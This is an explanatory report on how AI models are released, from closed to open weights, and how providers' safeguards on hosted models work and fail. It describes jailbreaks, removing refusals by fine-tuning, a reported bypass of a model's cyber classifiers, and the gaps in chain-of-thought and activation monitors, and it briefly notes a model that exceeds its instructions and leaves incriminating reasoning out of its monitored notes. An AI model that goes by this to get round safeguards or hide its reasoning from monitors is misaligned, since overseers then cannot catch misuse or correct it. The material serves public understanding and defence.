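# Between open and closed AI models: levels of release and how well closed-model safeguards hold

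## What a developer releases and what it keeps

Developers of artificial intelligence (AI) release their models in two main ways. Anyone can download and run an open model. A closed model stays on its developer's computers, and users send requests to it through an app or a programming interface. Many other arrangements exist, ranging from models that nobody outside the company may use to models whose every component is public. The choice affects who can use a model, who can study it, and who can step in when somebody uses it to cause harm, such as by breaking into computer systems or developing a biological weapon.

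### The parts of a model

The models behind today's chatbots are neural networks, which are layers of simple calculating units joined by connections. Each connection has a numerical strength, called a weight. During training, software runs examples through the network and adjusts the weights when the output is wrong. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) divides this work into stages. Pre-training on billions or trillions of pieces of text, images or sound takes weeks or months and uses tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. Post-training then refines the model, for instance by rewarding answers that people prefer. Developing a leading model costs hundreds of millions of dollars and produces a very long list of weights.

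Running the model takes only those weights and the inference code, a program that passes a request through them (Eiras, Petrov and colleagues, 2024, *Risks and Opportunities of Open-Source Generative AI*). *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (Solaiman, 2023) sorts the developer's other materials by what outsiders could do with them. Training data, notes on how it was collected and test results help outsiders judge a model's risks. Training code, settings and a technical paper help them build a copy from scratch. The groups overlap, since an exact copy also requires the original training data. Developers may withhold data because of privacy, consent or intellectual property, and code because they fear competitors or misuse. Many also publish a model card, a short document on a model's purpose, training data, test scores and safety features.

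In software, "open source" implies public source code and a permissive licence, but companies often use the term for any downloadable model. Meta's Llama models come with a restrictive licence and without their training code, so Bengio and colleagues prefer the term "open-weight". An open-weight model has weights that anyone can download, whether or not its data and code are public. The weights matter most for misuse, because anyone with them and a suitable computer can run the model.

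A model is one part of the product that people use. ChatGPT, for example, is a system that combines several models, such as GPT-5, with a chat window, web access and software that processes content. Such a system can include filters that block harmful requests or answers. These filters are separate from the weights, so somebody who downloads a model can run it without them.

### Chat app, API and download

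Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, reached the public in three forms within two weeks. Moonshot AI announced the model in October 2026 in its *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* and offered it immediately through its apps and its API (a programming interface that lets software send requests to a model). In the same post, the company promised to release the weights by 4 November.

In a chat app, a person can do little more than type requests and read the answers. An API lets a program send the requests, so other companies can build products on the model and researchers can test it with thousands of questions. The programmer Simon Willison tried Kimi through its API on the first day, using a command line to request a drawing of a pelican on a bicycle. *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Willison, 2026) gives the price as $2 per million tokens (fragments of words) sent and $10 per million received.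 Some providers also let API customers train the model further on their own examples. A model offered through an app or an API is called a "hosted model" because its weights stay on the provider's machines.

Moonshot AI's *Kimi-K3.1-Pro* page on Hugging Face, a website where developers share models, offers the model's files for download, along with a model card, a licence and a few lines of code for running it. Anyone who downloads the files can examine and alter the weights, pass on copies, and work with confidential data without sending it to anyone. The model is harder to run than to download because of its size. Its 2.8 trillion parameters, the numbers it learned in training, fill about 5.6 terabytes, or 1.4 in compressed form, according to 问舟 (2026), in *月之暗面 2.8 万亿参数 Kimi K3.1 Pro 开放权重，登顶 Agent Arena 开源模型榜*, a report on the Chinese technology site IT Home. That is too large for a single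 home computer, but a company or anyone else who can rent servers can run it. Many smaller open-weight models run on a user's own device.

### Safeguards and ways around them

A safeguard is a technical or organisational measure meant to stop users from getting harmful help from a model. The safeguard users meet most often is the refusal. For example, a library's chatbot might be told not to reveal the endings of detective novels. It refuses when a reader asks who the murderer is, but when the reader asks for a quiz about the book with an answer key, it names the murderer in the key.

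The reader has used a jailbreak, a technique that gets a model to give help its safeguards should have blocked. The reader only rephrased the request, without breaking anything in the library's computers or stealing a password. The same can happen when the forbidden subject is a weapon.

Fine-tuning is further training of a finished model on new examples. A hospital might fine-tune a model to draft medical notes. Developers also use fine-tuning to teach a model which requests to refuse, and fine-tuning on other examples can remove those refusals. Red-teaming is authorised testing in which experts act as attackers. Meta (2023) reported that its own team and outside testers wrote hostile prompts for its Llama 2 model, and that it used the results in further rounds of fine-tuning.

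### Control after release

After a model is released, where its weights are determines who can see how people use it, change its safeguards, fix a flaw, or withdraw it altogether.

| | Chat app | API | Downloaded weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who can see the use? | The provider | The provider sees the requests, but may know little about the people using a customer's product | Only whoever runs the copy |
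| Who can change the safeguards? | The provider | The provider; customers can add their own | Whoever holds the copy |
| Who can patch a flaw? | The provider, for all users at once | The provider, for all customers at once | The developer can publish a new version, but each holder decides whether to install it |
| Who can withdraw the model? | The provider | The provider, for one customer or for all | Nobody, once copies have spread |

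The first row has had practical consequences. In a comment to a US government agency, OpenAI (2024) described working with Microsoft to find and disrupt state-backed hackers who were using its hosted models GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4 in their operations. OpenAI argued that if the weights had been public, the hackers could have run the models on their own hardware without dealing with the company. OpenAI has an interest in this argument because it sells hosted access, and the case covers only the hackers it caught. The reasoning is still sound, because a developer cannot monitor a computer it has no connection to.

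A provider also can't always see who is using its model. Solaiman notes that approved users can share their login details or screens with people the provider never vetted. When a customer builds a product on an API, the provider deals with the customer, not directly with the people typing the requests. When OpenAI (2020) opened its first API, it therefore reviewed each application before launch, asking who the end users would be and how the customer planned to deal with misuse.

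A released model is hard to withdraw. In April 2024, Microsoft researchers published a language model, WizardLM 2, and took it down a few hours later. They had "accidentally missed" a required test for toxic output, according to a statement that Android Authority reproduced. By then several people had downloaded the model and put it back online, according to 404 Media's *Microsoft Deleted Its LLM Because It Didn’t Get a Safety Test*. Sites such as GitHub and Hugging Face can delete such copies, and Bengio and colleagues consider this a significant barrier to casual wrongdoers. Deletion does not stop a determined person who has saved the files or knows where to find another copy.

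Whoever runs a downloaded model controls it, and that is often another company. When Meta released Llama 2, Microsoft offered it on Azure, its cloud service, and added its own content filters. A host like this can monitor its customers and cut them off, much as OpenAI can. But unlike a customer of a closed model, a customer who dislikes the filters can run the same weights elsewhere.

### From GPT-2 to today's open-weight models

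The debate over releasing language models took shape in February 2019, when OpenAI announced GPT-2, a model with 1.5 billion parameters that could write several coherent paragraphs. In *Better language models and their implications* (2019), OpenAI said it would withhold the weights, the dataset and the training code, and release only a much smaller version of the model. It feared that people would use the full model to produce misleading news, spam and impersonations at scale. MIT Technology Review reported that some researchers thought the decision a smart precaution and others a publicity stunt.

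In May OpenAI made the decision a policy of "staged release", under which it would publish larger and larger versions and study the effects after each step. The first version had 124 million parameters, and versions with 355 million and 774 million followed in May and August. By August, OpenAI wrote, it had spoken with more than five groups that had replicated GPT-2, and the chipmaker NVIDIA had trained a version more than five times the size of the original. Withholding the weights could delay access to such models, but only as long as other capable groups also held back.

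OpenAI released the full GPT-2 model in November 2019. Researchers at Cornell University had asked people to rate the credibility of its text, and it scored 6.91 out of 10, compared with 6.72 for the version already public, so the final release seemed to add little risk. Another partner, the Middlebury Institute, had shown that extremists could fine-tune GPT-2 to write propaganda. OpenAI nevertheless reported "no strong evidence of misuse so far", but conceded that it could not be aware of every threat. Nine months without a visible disaster is limited evidence about whether staged release works, since the model may have been too weak to help criminals much.

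OpenAI changed course with GPT-3, a far more capable model, which it offered in June 2020 only through its API. It gave three reasons: the income would pay for its research, few outsiders could afford to run so large a model themselves, and it could respond to misuse by adjusting or ending access. Other large companies also kept their strongest models in-house. Solaiman found that, among language models announced between 2018 and 2022, those with fewer than six billion parameters tended to be open, while more powerful ones tended to be closed, especially those from large companies.

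In February 2023 Meta tried a middle course, offering its LLaMA models, with up to 65 billion parameters, to researchers it approved case by case, under a licence that ruled out commercial use (*Introducing LLaMA*, 2023). In early March somebody posted a download link on the message board 4chan, and copies spread across the internet. CyberScoop's *Powerful Meta large language model widely available online* quotes Chris Meserole, then at the Brookings Institution, who thought this the worst possible outcome because the model was still fairly closed to the general public but within reach of "every malicious actor that seeks it out". According to Vaughan-Nichols's *Meta releases big new open source AI large language model* (2023), Meta sent takedown orders to GitHub and Hugging Face but eventually gave up.

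In July 2023 Meta released the successor, Llama 2, for anyone to download, free for research and most commercial use. It argued that openness was safer as well as fairer, because thousands of outside developers would test the models and help to solve their problems. That is a good argument about finding flaws but a weaker one about repairing them, because the developer cannot change the copies that people already have. Eiras and colleagues conclude that the benefits of open models outweigh the risks, though they count the inability to recall or update the models as a net drawback. They give more weight to what open models do for research and for people who could never afford to train one.

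Until January 2025, the dispute concerned open models that were clearly weaker than the best closed ones. That month the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, an open-weight model that matched OpenAI's o1 on a number of tests. In August, OpenAI published two open-weight language models, its first since GPT-2. Kimi K3.1 Pro now leads the open-weight field, and *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) estimates that it is about three months behind the best closed models. Amazon released the strongest American open-weight model, Ergo, on 1 December 2026.

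A developer deciding today whether to publish its weights is therefore deciding whether to release abilities close to the best that anyone can buy. The case for keeping the weights rests on the powers in the table, since the provider of a hosted model can monitor its use, patch it and withdraw it. But an attacker may not need the weights. Solaiman observed in 2023 that a system can be vulnerable even when outsiders can only send it queries, and a user with a working jailbreak gets the harmful answer from a closed model too, at least until the provider notices. The protection that closed release gives therefore depends partly on how hard its safeguards are to break.

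## The levels between fully closed and fully open

Most releases are neither fully closed nor fully open. In February 2023 Solaiman, a researcher at Hugging Face, sorted the generative AI systems of the previous five years into six levels of access, from models that nobody outside the company that made them can use to models whose parts are all public.

### Solaiman's six levels

Nobody outside the developer can use or inspect a fully closed model. Sometimes only one team inside the developer has access, and the public may not know that the model exists. In other cases the developer announces the model and shows samples of the model's output, as Google did with its image generator Imagen. Solaiman warns that developers choose those samples. A developer that shows only pictures of animals gives outsiders no way to judge how its model depicts people.

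At the next level, staged release, a developer widens access over a planned period and looks for misuse between stages, as OpenAI did with GPT-2. With hosted access, people use the model through the developer's own interface, such as a chat app. Solaiman's example is Midjourney, an image generator available through a website or the chat service Discord. API access, the next level, allows more research. For example, outsiders used testing software from EleutherAI, a research collective, to work out the sizes of OpenAI's GPT-3 models through the API.

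Users of a downloadable model can study and alter its weights, but the developer withholds other parts, such as the training data. A fully open release adds the remaining parts, including the data and training code, with enough documentation to make them usable. EleutherAI released its language model GPT-J this way, along with the Pile, the dataset it was trained on. BigScience, a community of more than a thousand researchers, produced another fully open model, BLOOM. Its roughly 30 working groups covered subjects from the choice of data to the project's carbon footprint.

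With each step towards full openness, outsiders can examine a model more thoroughly and the developer has less control over its use. Solaiman treats gating, which means choosing who gets access, as a separate decision. A developer can gate a hosted model, an API or a download, or open it to everybody. By definition, a fully open release is not gated.

### A finer scale

Brammer (2023), in *How Does Access Impact Risk?*, refined the list into a seven-level scale for the Institute for Security and Technology, an American think tank.

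| Level | What outsiders get | Solaiman's nearest level |
|---|---|---|
| 0. Fully closed | Nothing | Fully closed |
| 1. Paper publication | A technical description | None |
| 2. Query API | Answers to requests | Hosted or API |
| 3. Modular API | Answers, plus some information about the model itself | API |
| 4. Gated download | The weights, after registration or approval | Downloadable |
| 5. Ungated download | The weights, for anyone | Downloadable |
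| 6. Fully open | Every component | Fully open |

Staged release is not on this scale because Brammer leaves out timing. Papers have their own level because they can help people build or copy a model. The readers who gain most are skilled enough to apply a paper's ideas but could not have discovered them alone.

A query API returns only the model's answer. A modular API might also return the probability that the model gave to each possible next word, or details of how the developer trained it. A researcher can then investigate why the model answered as it did, while the provider logs the work and can end it at any time. But the extra information also makes the model easier to reverse-engineer.

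A developer that gates a model's download learns who asked for a copy and can set terms of use. Meta gated the download of OPT-175B, a language model it released in 2022. Brammer expects gates to prevent little, since a model can leak once people have downloaded it, and calls the risks of gated and ungated downloads only "marginally different".

Brammer also rated six kinds of risk at each level. The ratings are informed opinion, based on interviews, a survey and the judgement of a working group. The risk of malicious use is rated low for closed models and papers, low-medium for query APIs, medium for modular APIs, medium-high for both kinds of download, and high for fully open models.

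Other risks do not rise as steadily with access. One is "capability overhang", meaning abilities that the developer did not foresee. Brammer rates it low-medium for a published paper, low again for both kinds of API, and medium-high for downloads. The rating drops for APIs because a provider can watch how people use a hosted model and act when something unexpected turns up.

The "high" malicious-use rating for fully open releases is harder to defend. A fully open release differs from an ungated download mainly in including training data and code, which are more useful for building a new model than for misusing the existing one. Brammer supports the rating with an experiment in which researchers cheaply removed the safety training from a Llama 2 model. Meta had published that model's weights but not its training data, so the experiment is evidence about the risk of releasing weights, not about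 any added risk from releasing everything else.

### What a single line leaves out

Both scales place releases along one line, which Brammer concedes is a simplification. One difficulty is that a developer can open some parts of a model and keep others back. Meta restricted who could have the weights of OPT-175B, but according to Solaiman it had trained the model on public datasets compiled by other organisations. Moonshot AI offered the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro to everyone, but not the training data. If the training data is public, someone who suspects that a model did well on an exam because it had already seen the questions can search the data for them. A company that wants to adapt a model for its own products will care much more about the weights.

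Models are also hard to classify because their level can change over time. Solaiman classified GPT-2 as a staged release because OpenAI introduced it that way, but noted that by 2023 it might count as downloadable. A staged release moves a model through the other levels. Moonshot AI, for example, first hosted Kimi on 23 October 2026. The promised weights were on Hugging Face by 5 November, according to TechNode's *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3.1 Pro model weights* (2026).

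A developer can also release a model in stages, first to a limited group and later to a wider one. According to TechSpot's *Anthropic launches powerful Fable 5 model publicly* (2026), Anthropic gave about 150 organisations a preview of its Mythos model from April 2026 and offered a version to the general public in June.

Stages are useful only if the developer learns something during them and can still change course. Solaiman estimates that serious research into a model's social effects takes several weeks at least, and sometimes years. Moonshot AI allowed twelve days and had announced the end date at the start. Stability AI also kept control of its image generator Stable Diffusion for twelve days in 2022. It had planned to host the model first and publish the weights later, but somebody leaked them.

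A further problem is that people may be unable to use what a developer has released. Solaiman, Bommasani and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Release*, distinguish between a model being available and its being accessible. They divide accessibility into three parts:

- Resourcing is whether people can afford the computers, storage and electricity.
- Technical usability is whether they have the skills, or an interface simple enough to make up for the lack of them.
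- Utility is whether the model does what they need, for example in their language or with the kind of files they have.

Running an open-weight model on one's own premises can be expensive. Solaiman and colleagues calculated that DeepSeek-V3 needed at least eight Nvidia H200 chips, which at about $32,000 each came to $256,000, not including servers. DeepSeek's own API charged $1.10 per million tokens of output. By the same method, Kimi K3.1 Pro, whose compressed files fill 1.4 terabytes, would need roughly 1.7 terabytes once a fifth is added for working memory. That would take about twelve H200 chips, costing some $384,000. Although anyone can download Kimi, most people who use it will do so on somebody else's machines.

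People with no technical skill, including criminals, can do more with a closed model in an easy-to-use app than with a model's weights alone. A model's release level is therefore a poor guide to how many people will use it, or for what.

However, barriers of cost and skill tend to fall. People can rent chips by the hour, and free software makes models easier to run. Developers also use distillation, which trains a small model on a large one's answers. Solaiman and colleagues note that one distilled version of DeepSeek's R1 model runs on a personal computer. Weights that few people can use today may be usable by many in a few years, and by then the developer will be unable to take them back.

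### Six releases compared

A company that keeps its model's weights private can still vary who gets access and which safeguards apply, as Anthropic did in June 2026. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026) announced two products built on the same underlying model. Anyone can use Fable 5, but its safeguards pass requests on some topics to an older and weaker model, Claude Opus 4.8. The company said this happened in fewer than 5% of sessions on average, and admitted that the safeguards would sometimes catch harmless requests. Mythos 5, which has some of those safeguards lifted, went only to a small group of cyber defenders and infrastructure providers, in a programme that Anthropic runs with the US government.

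The table compares these two with four other releases. The three older ones are GPT-4, which illustrates hosted fine-tuning, OPT-175B, which illustrates a gated download, and GPT-J, which illustrates public training data. The Allen Institute for AI has published its more recent OLMo models in much the same way as GPT-J.

| Release | Weights | Training data | Who can fine-tune it | User vetting | Developer's monitoring | Can the developer revoke access? |
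|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 (2026) | Kept by Anthropic | Private | Customers, if Anthropic offers it | None; generally available | Yes | Yes |
| Claude Mythos 5 (2026) | Kept by Anthropic | Private | Customers, if Anthropic offers it | Selected partners only | Yes | Yes |
| GPT-4 (2023) | Kept by OpenAI | Private | Customers, through OpenAI | None; generally available | Yes | Yes |
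| OPT-175B (2022) | Download on approval | Public datasets | Anyone with a copy | Application to Meta | None of downloaded copies | On paper only |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro (2026) | Open download | Not released | Anyone with a copy | None | Only on its own service | Only on its own service |
| GPT-J (2021) | Open download | Public | Anyone with a copy | None | None of downloaded copies | No |

One release is clearly more open than another if it provides at least as much in every respect and more in at least one. For example, GPT-J is more open than Kimi because both have open weights, but only GPT-J's training data is also available. This ranking is a partial order, which means that some pairs can't be ranked.

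Fable 5 and Mythos 5 can't simply be ranked by openness. Fable 5 is open to far more people, while Mythos 5 gives its few users more of the model's capabilities. The weights of both stay on Anthropic's servers, so a scale based only on access to weights puts them at the same level. Ranking them requires deciding how much a wider audience counts against a stronger tool, and that depends on the danger in question. A regulator worried about thousands of petty fraudsters would look first at Fable 5, while one worried about a single hacker inside a trusted organisation would look at Mythos 5. Kimi and OPT-175B can't be ranked either, since Kimi has more open weights and OPT-175B has more open data.

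Monitoring also varies in ways the table's column doesn't show. With its earlier models, Anthropic let paying customers opt out of having their data stored. In June, for Fable 5 and Mythos 5, it began keeping all traffic for 30 days to help it detect new kinds of attack and reduce false alarms, according to iTnews' *Anthropic releases Mythos-class model for public use*. In September it launched updated versions, Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, and kept the division between public and vetted users. Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026) reports that Anthropic also introduced a system for business customers. Anthropic said this would protect privacy as well as storing nothing would, while still letting the company police malicious use. A provider can thus change its monitoring for all its customers at once and revise it a few months later.

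### The step at the weights

The best argument for keeping the simple words "open" and "closed" is that a provider can reverse a hosted model's move from one arrangement to another, but can't reverse publishing the weights. A company that keeps its weights can go on monitoring, patching and withdrawing the model, but it loses those powers over any copy that someone else holds.

When a developer does not know whether its model is dangerous, wrongly withholding the weights is easier to correct than wrongly publishing them. If the developer hosts the model and problems appear, it can add filters, restrict the model to vetted users or shut it down. Once it has published the weights, it can only warn people and publish a safer model, and anyone who prefers the dangerous version can keep it. A developer that was too cautious about a harmless model can publish it six months later, although researchers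 and small companies will have gone without it in the meantime and power will have stayed with the few firms that run such models. Much of the disagreement about open models is over how much weight to give these harms of delay.

Constantin (2026), in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*, reports that Moonshot AI removed hacking data before it released the model's weights, apparently to prepare for the release. The provider of a hosted model can block hacking requests after launch and change the block when it fails, but a developer that publishes its weights has to make the model itself safer beforehand and hope that nobody restores the skill with further training.

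Brammer says that developers cannot undo a release, but applies this only to fully open models. It applies equally to an ungated download like Kimi, because recalling a model means recalling its weights, whether or not the training data is public. The large step is therefore from the modular API to the first level that allows downloads. Brammer's ratings for capability overhang jump there, from low to medium-high. The ratings for malicious use rise by only one grade, the same as between the two kinds of API, which probably understates the difference.

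Gated downloads might break the step into two smaller ones, because the developer knows who has the weights and can hold them to a contract. Solaiman calls gating "unreliable as a technical mechanism" for downloads because researchers share files within their circles, but adds that it still creates a barrier.

Limiting access to approved recipients protects the weights less as the number of recipients grows. If each recipient independently has a probability *p* of leaking the weights, the probability of at least one leak among *n* recipients is 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ. If *p* is 1%, the chance of a leak is 10% with ten recipients, 63% with a hundred, and more than 99% with five hundred. Real recipients aren't independent or equally careless, and the 1% is only an illustration. But Meta's experience with LLaMA fits the pattern, since the weights leaked about a week after the company began taking requests.

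Access controls can also fail on a hosted model, for example when an approved user shares a password, but the provider can cancel the password and leave the borrower with only the answers already received. If someone leaks a downloaded model, the developer has no way to stop the file from working. Limiting a gated download to a few institutions with a lot to lose may prevent a leak for a long time, perhaps permanently, and until one happens the release resembles hosting more than publication. It still depends on every recipient's good conduct for as long as the model remains dangerous.

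The finer levels are still useful despite the threshold, because "closed" covers both Fable 5 and Mythos 5 as well as models that no outsider has ever used, and "open" doesn't indicate whether anyone can inspect the training data. A developer can also lose control of its weights unintentionally, as Stability AI did. Proposals for release policy therefore tend to use several tiers and call for the most evidence before a developer publishes weights.

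### Open models in European law

The European Union's AI Act bases some legal duties on these distinctions. It regulates general-purpose models, which can perform a wide range of tasks and include the large language models behind chatbots. Under Article 53, a company that places one on the European market must write technical documentation for regulators and give information to businesses that build on the model. It must also have a policy for complying with copyright law and publish a summary of its training content.

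Open-source models are exempt from the first two duties, but only if they meet a strict definition. The licence must let people freely use, modify and redistribute the model, and the weights and information about the model's architecture and use must be public. The training data does not have to be public, so a model can count as open source under European law while falling short of Solaiman's top level.

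A gated download like OPT-175B would not qualify, because its weights are not publicly available. Meta called Llama 2 open source, but it would probably not qualify either. Its licence requires companies with more than 700 million users to seek separate permission, and forbids using the model to improve rival models. Guidelines that the European Commission issued in 2025 rule out licences with such conditions.

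The exemption also doesn't cover the most powerful models, which the Act classifies as having "systemic risk". A model is presumed to be in this category if its training took more than 10²⁵ calculations. Meta reported about 3.8 × 10²⁵ for Llama 3.1 405B. The Commission can add models trained with less computation if they are capable enough. Developers of systemic-risk models must test them, reduce the risks they find, report serious incidents and protect the models from theft, whether or not the weights are public.

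The Act treats open release more lightly, although it is the only kind of release that nobody can undo. The duties it waives concern documentation, and publishing a model already supplies much of what that documentation would contain. For the strongest models, where an irreversible mistake could do the most harm, the Act does not waive the safety duties, even if the models are open. Its weak point is that it identifies these models by the amount of computation used in training, which is only a rough measure of danger. Distillation can give a small model much of a large one's ability, and the Commission would have to notice such a model and designate it.

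EU legislators amended the Act in 2026. The European Parliament's research briefing *AI Act* (2025), last updated in October 2026, describes postponed deadlines for high-risk systems and some new prohibitions, and mentions no change to the open-source exemption. Botmonster Tech's *EU AI Act rules and deadlines for developers in 2026* (2026), a guide written after the amendment, still has a section on the exemption and its limits. Andrš (2026) argues in *You Don't Have to Sell It to Be Bound by It* that the Act may also cover models that their developers never release to the public.

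The EU AI Act's duties for general-purpose models have applied since August 2025, but the European Commission could not enforce them until 2 August 2026. *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026) reports that the Commission can now evaluate models, restrict access to them, and fine companies up to 3% of their worldwide turnover or €15 million. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reports that by late November the Commission was questioning OpenAI and Anthropic about safety incidents. Article 93 of the Act also lets the Commission require a company to recall a model. Anthropic could obey such an order for Fable 5 by switching off access in Europe. Moonshot AI could close its service and remove Kimi's files from Hugging Face, but everyone who had already downloaded them would still have a working copy.

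## How safeguards on a hosted model work

The provider of a hosted model can inspect a request before the model answers, while it answers and for weeks afterwards. The largest providers use several safeguards together, hoping that one will catch what another misses. Anthropic calls this approach "defense in depth" in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026).

Suppose someone asks Claude Fable 5 to find a flaw in a company's login software and write a program that exploits it. The same request, word for word, could come from a thief or from a penetration tester whom the company has hired to break in and report the weaknesses.

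### From request to answer

The earliest safeguard is refusal training, the fine-tuning that teaches a model which requests to turn down. According to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the company trained Astra with two versions of this refusal boundary. Under the ordinary version, the model helps with some dual-use work, which is useful to both attackers and defenders. Under the stricter version, which OpenAI applies to accounts it considers risky, the model refuses most of that work.

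Refusal training has a built-in weakness because the same model both judges a request and carries it out. If a cover story misleads the model, it will help with a harmful request. Providers therefore add classifiers, smaller models that flag or block harmful requests and answers.

Fable 5's classifiers for hacking work in two stages, according to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026). As a model processes text, its units produce numbers known as activations. In the first stage, a simple detector called a probe checks these numbers for suspicious patterns. It can screen all traffic with little extra computation because the model has to calculate the activations anyway. A user may be able to disguise a request from a filter that checks only the words, but the model still has to interpret the request correctly to help, and that interpretation can show in its activations.

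If the probe flags a conversation, a separate language model examines it, and the system uses both results to determine whether to block it. Anthropic trained its cyber classifiers on examples of forbidden exchanges, including some altered to resemble jailbreaks, and on attacks generated by automated red-teaming software. It gave extra weight to long, multi-step tasks, which it considers the main route to widespread abuse.

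According to Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable models*, the checks cover everything the model reads, including files and search results, so text that the user never typed can trigger a block. The checks also continue while the model is answering. In the login example, the system might let the request through and step in only when the model starts to write the exploit. A long task can run for some time before the system stops it. When Anthropic ran Fable 5 on ExploitBench, a test of building exploits for known browser flaws, the safeguards flagged 407 of 410 attempts, but only after 27 turns on average.

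OpenAI's design for GPT-6 Astra also has two stages. Several fast classifiers, some of them based on activations, check whether a conversation concerns hacking or biological and chemical risks. If any of them flags it, a language model that OpenAI calls a "safety reasoner" compares the response with a list of threats and blocks it if the risk is high. For higher-risk uses, activation classifiers can also pause an answer partway through for a separate check, and the answer resumes if the content is harmless. OpenAI introduced this feature with GPT-5.6 and has to retrain the classifiers for each model because activation patterns differ between models.

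Another monitor examines Astra's chain of thought, the working notes the model writes for itself. It is mainly meant to catch the model exceeding its instructions, for example by deleting files without permission, rather than malicious users. The monitor runs alongside the model, so harm can occur before it intervenes. It also works less well if the notes omit important information, and OpenAI found Astra less likely than GPT-5.6 Sol to write down incriminating information.

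### Blocking or handing over

When Fable 5's classifiers block a request in one of Anthropic's apps, an older model answers instead. Anthropic still sends hacking requests to Opus 4.8, as it did at launch, but now sends biology and chemistry requests to the newer Opus 5. The user sees a notice, and the conversation stays with the older model until the user switches back. The API instead returns a refusal with a reason by default, and customers who want an automatic hand-over have to set it up. If someone tries to extract Fable's hidden reasoning, the system blocks the request and no other model answers it.

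The hand-over limits what an attacker can gain while still giving an honest user some help. ExploitBench measures 16 steps towards a working exploit. With all safeguards off, the model underlying Fable 5 completed an average of 10.75 steps and Opus 4.8 completed 5.56. An attacker whose request goes to Opus 4.8 therefore gets no more than that model already offered, and its own safeguards may also block the request. OpenAI's safety reasoner, by contrast, blocks the response.

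### After the answer

Some misuse doesn't show up in any single request. The thief could ask for an explanation of the login software on Monday, have the model look for one type of flaw on Tuesday, and use a second account for the rest on Wednesday. To notice the pattern, a provider has to compare requests over time.

Anthropic's *Covered Models* gives this as the reason for keeping Fable 5 and Mythos 5 conversations for at least 30 days. Automated systems review the stored data, and Anthropic logs any access by its staff. OpenAI lets eligible API customers choose zero data retention, which means it keeps neither their prompts nor the answers. OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026) acknowledges that the existing checks for these customers evaluate each interaction separately. According to Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires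 data logs* (2026), OpenAI began testing a system called Private Safety Processing in August. It looks for patterns across interactions and sends OpenAI only a narrow safety signal.

Anthropic has since moved in the same direction. Its Enterprise Frontier Safeguards let business customers keep their conversations in their own cloud storage while Anthropic runs the detection. Help Net Security's *Anthropic’s Enterprise Frontier Safeguards lets your Claude logs stay in your cloud* reports that eligible customers could use Fable 5 and 5.1 with zero retention until they got access to the system. So Anthropic was willing, at least temporarily, to run these models without the records it had said they required.

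When an account's activity crosses a risk threshold, OpenAI may examine it with additional software and sometimes human reviewers. It can then apply stricter blocking, invite the user to apply for vetted access, or suspend or ban the account. Businesses that build on the API can attach an identifier to each of their users, so OpenAI can act against one person without cutting off the whole product. This partly solves the problem that a provider often doesn't know who is behind an API customer's requests.

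Providers also rely on outsiders to find weaknesses. Before releasing Fable 5, Anthropic ran a bug bounty, a programme that rewards people for reporting flaws. It later opened a channel on HackerOne, a platform for reporting flaws, and began setting up a team to watch for reports around the clock. OpenAI has a similar rapid-response programme.

When someone reports a way around a hosted model's safeguards, the developer can patch it for every user at once. In June 2026, Amazon researchers found a way around Fable 5's cyber safeguards, and a US government order prompted Anthropic to suspend the model. By the end of the month, Anthropic had trained a new classifier that blocks the reported technique in more than 99% of cases. Anthropic said the classifier also flags harmless requests more often during routine coding and debugging.

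### The safety margin

A provider can adjust how readily a classifier blocks requests. A more sensitive setting stops more attacks but also more legitimate work, and the choice is hardest for dual-use requests.

Anthropic divides cybersecurity requests into four categories:

- Prohibited work, such as writing ransomware, helps attackers far more than defenders. Fable 5's classifiers should always block it.
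- High-risk dual-use work includes penetration testing and developing exploits. The classifiers should block this too, so both the tester and the thief in the example would fail. Anthropic intends to keep this rule until it has better ways to limit access to people it knows to be trustworthy.
- Low-risk dual-use work includes scanning public systems and finding flaws that other tools can already find. Anthropic expects to allow many of these requests but still blocks a large fraction.
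- Benign work includes fixing known flaws and analysing logs. Anthropic does not aim to block it, but sometimes does.

The safety margin is the set of requests that Anthropic blocks even though they are probably harmless. The company made it much wider for Fable 5 than for any earlier model. With this margin, a jailbreak that fools the classifier only slightly may unlock a low-risk task without unlocking a dangerous one.

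### The cost of false alarms

A false positive is a harmless request that a safeguard blocks. Even a low false-positive rate can affect many people, because almost all requests are harmless. For example, if one in 100,000 requests were harmful, a service that received 10 million requests a day would receive only 100 harmful ones.

| | Narrow margin | Wide margin |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful requests caught | 90 of 100 | 99 of 100 |
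| False-positive rate | 1% | 5% |
| Harmless requests blocked | 99,999 | 499,995 |

With the narrow margin, only about one blocked request in 1,100 is harmful. The wide margin catches nine more harmful requests but blocks about 400,000 more harmless ones, or some 44,000 for each additional harmful one. That is far too many to block to prevent petty fraud, but it might be reasonable for a weapon that could kill thousands of people. Sending blocked requests to an older model makes the wide margin easier to justify, since most of those 400,000 requests would still get an answer.

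The calculation also implies that a provider shouldn't ban people after a single flag, since nearly all of those banned would be innocent. Counting repeated flags helps less than it might seem, because some users trigger more false positives than others. A penetration tester could set off the classifier every working day with legitimate requests.

### What developers disclose

Anthropic reported at launch that Fable 5 had hand-overs in fewer than 5% of sessions. This is not a false-positive rate, because it includes sessions in which the block was correct and a session can contain many requests. It also averages over people with very different jobs. SC Media's *‘Mythos-level’ Fable model released to public* quotes Valentina Palmiotti, a security researcher at IBM, who complained that Fable rejected "even innocuous tasks like reading a blog post". Another security specialist, Matt Suiche,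 found that asking for secure code triggered the safeguards.

Scientists had similar trouble. *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, an article on the education site DeepLearning.AI, describes how the safeguards interfered with independent evaluators' tests. Fable 5's score on GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, fell from 93.18% to 55.56%.

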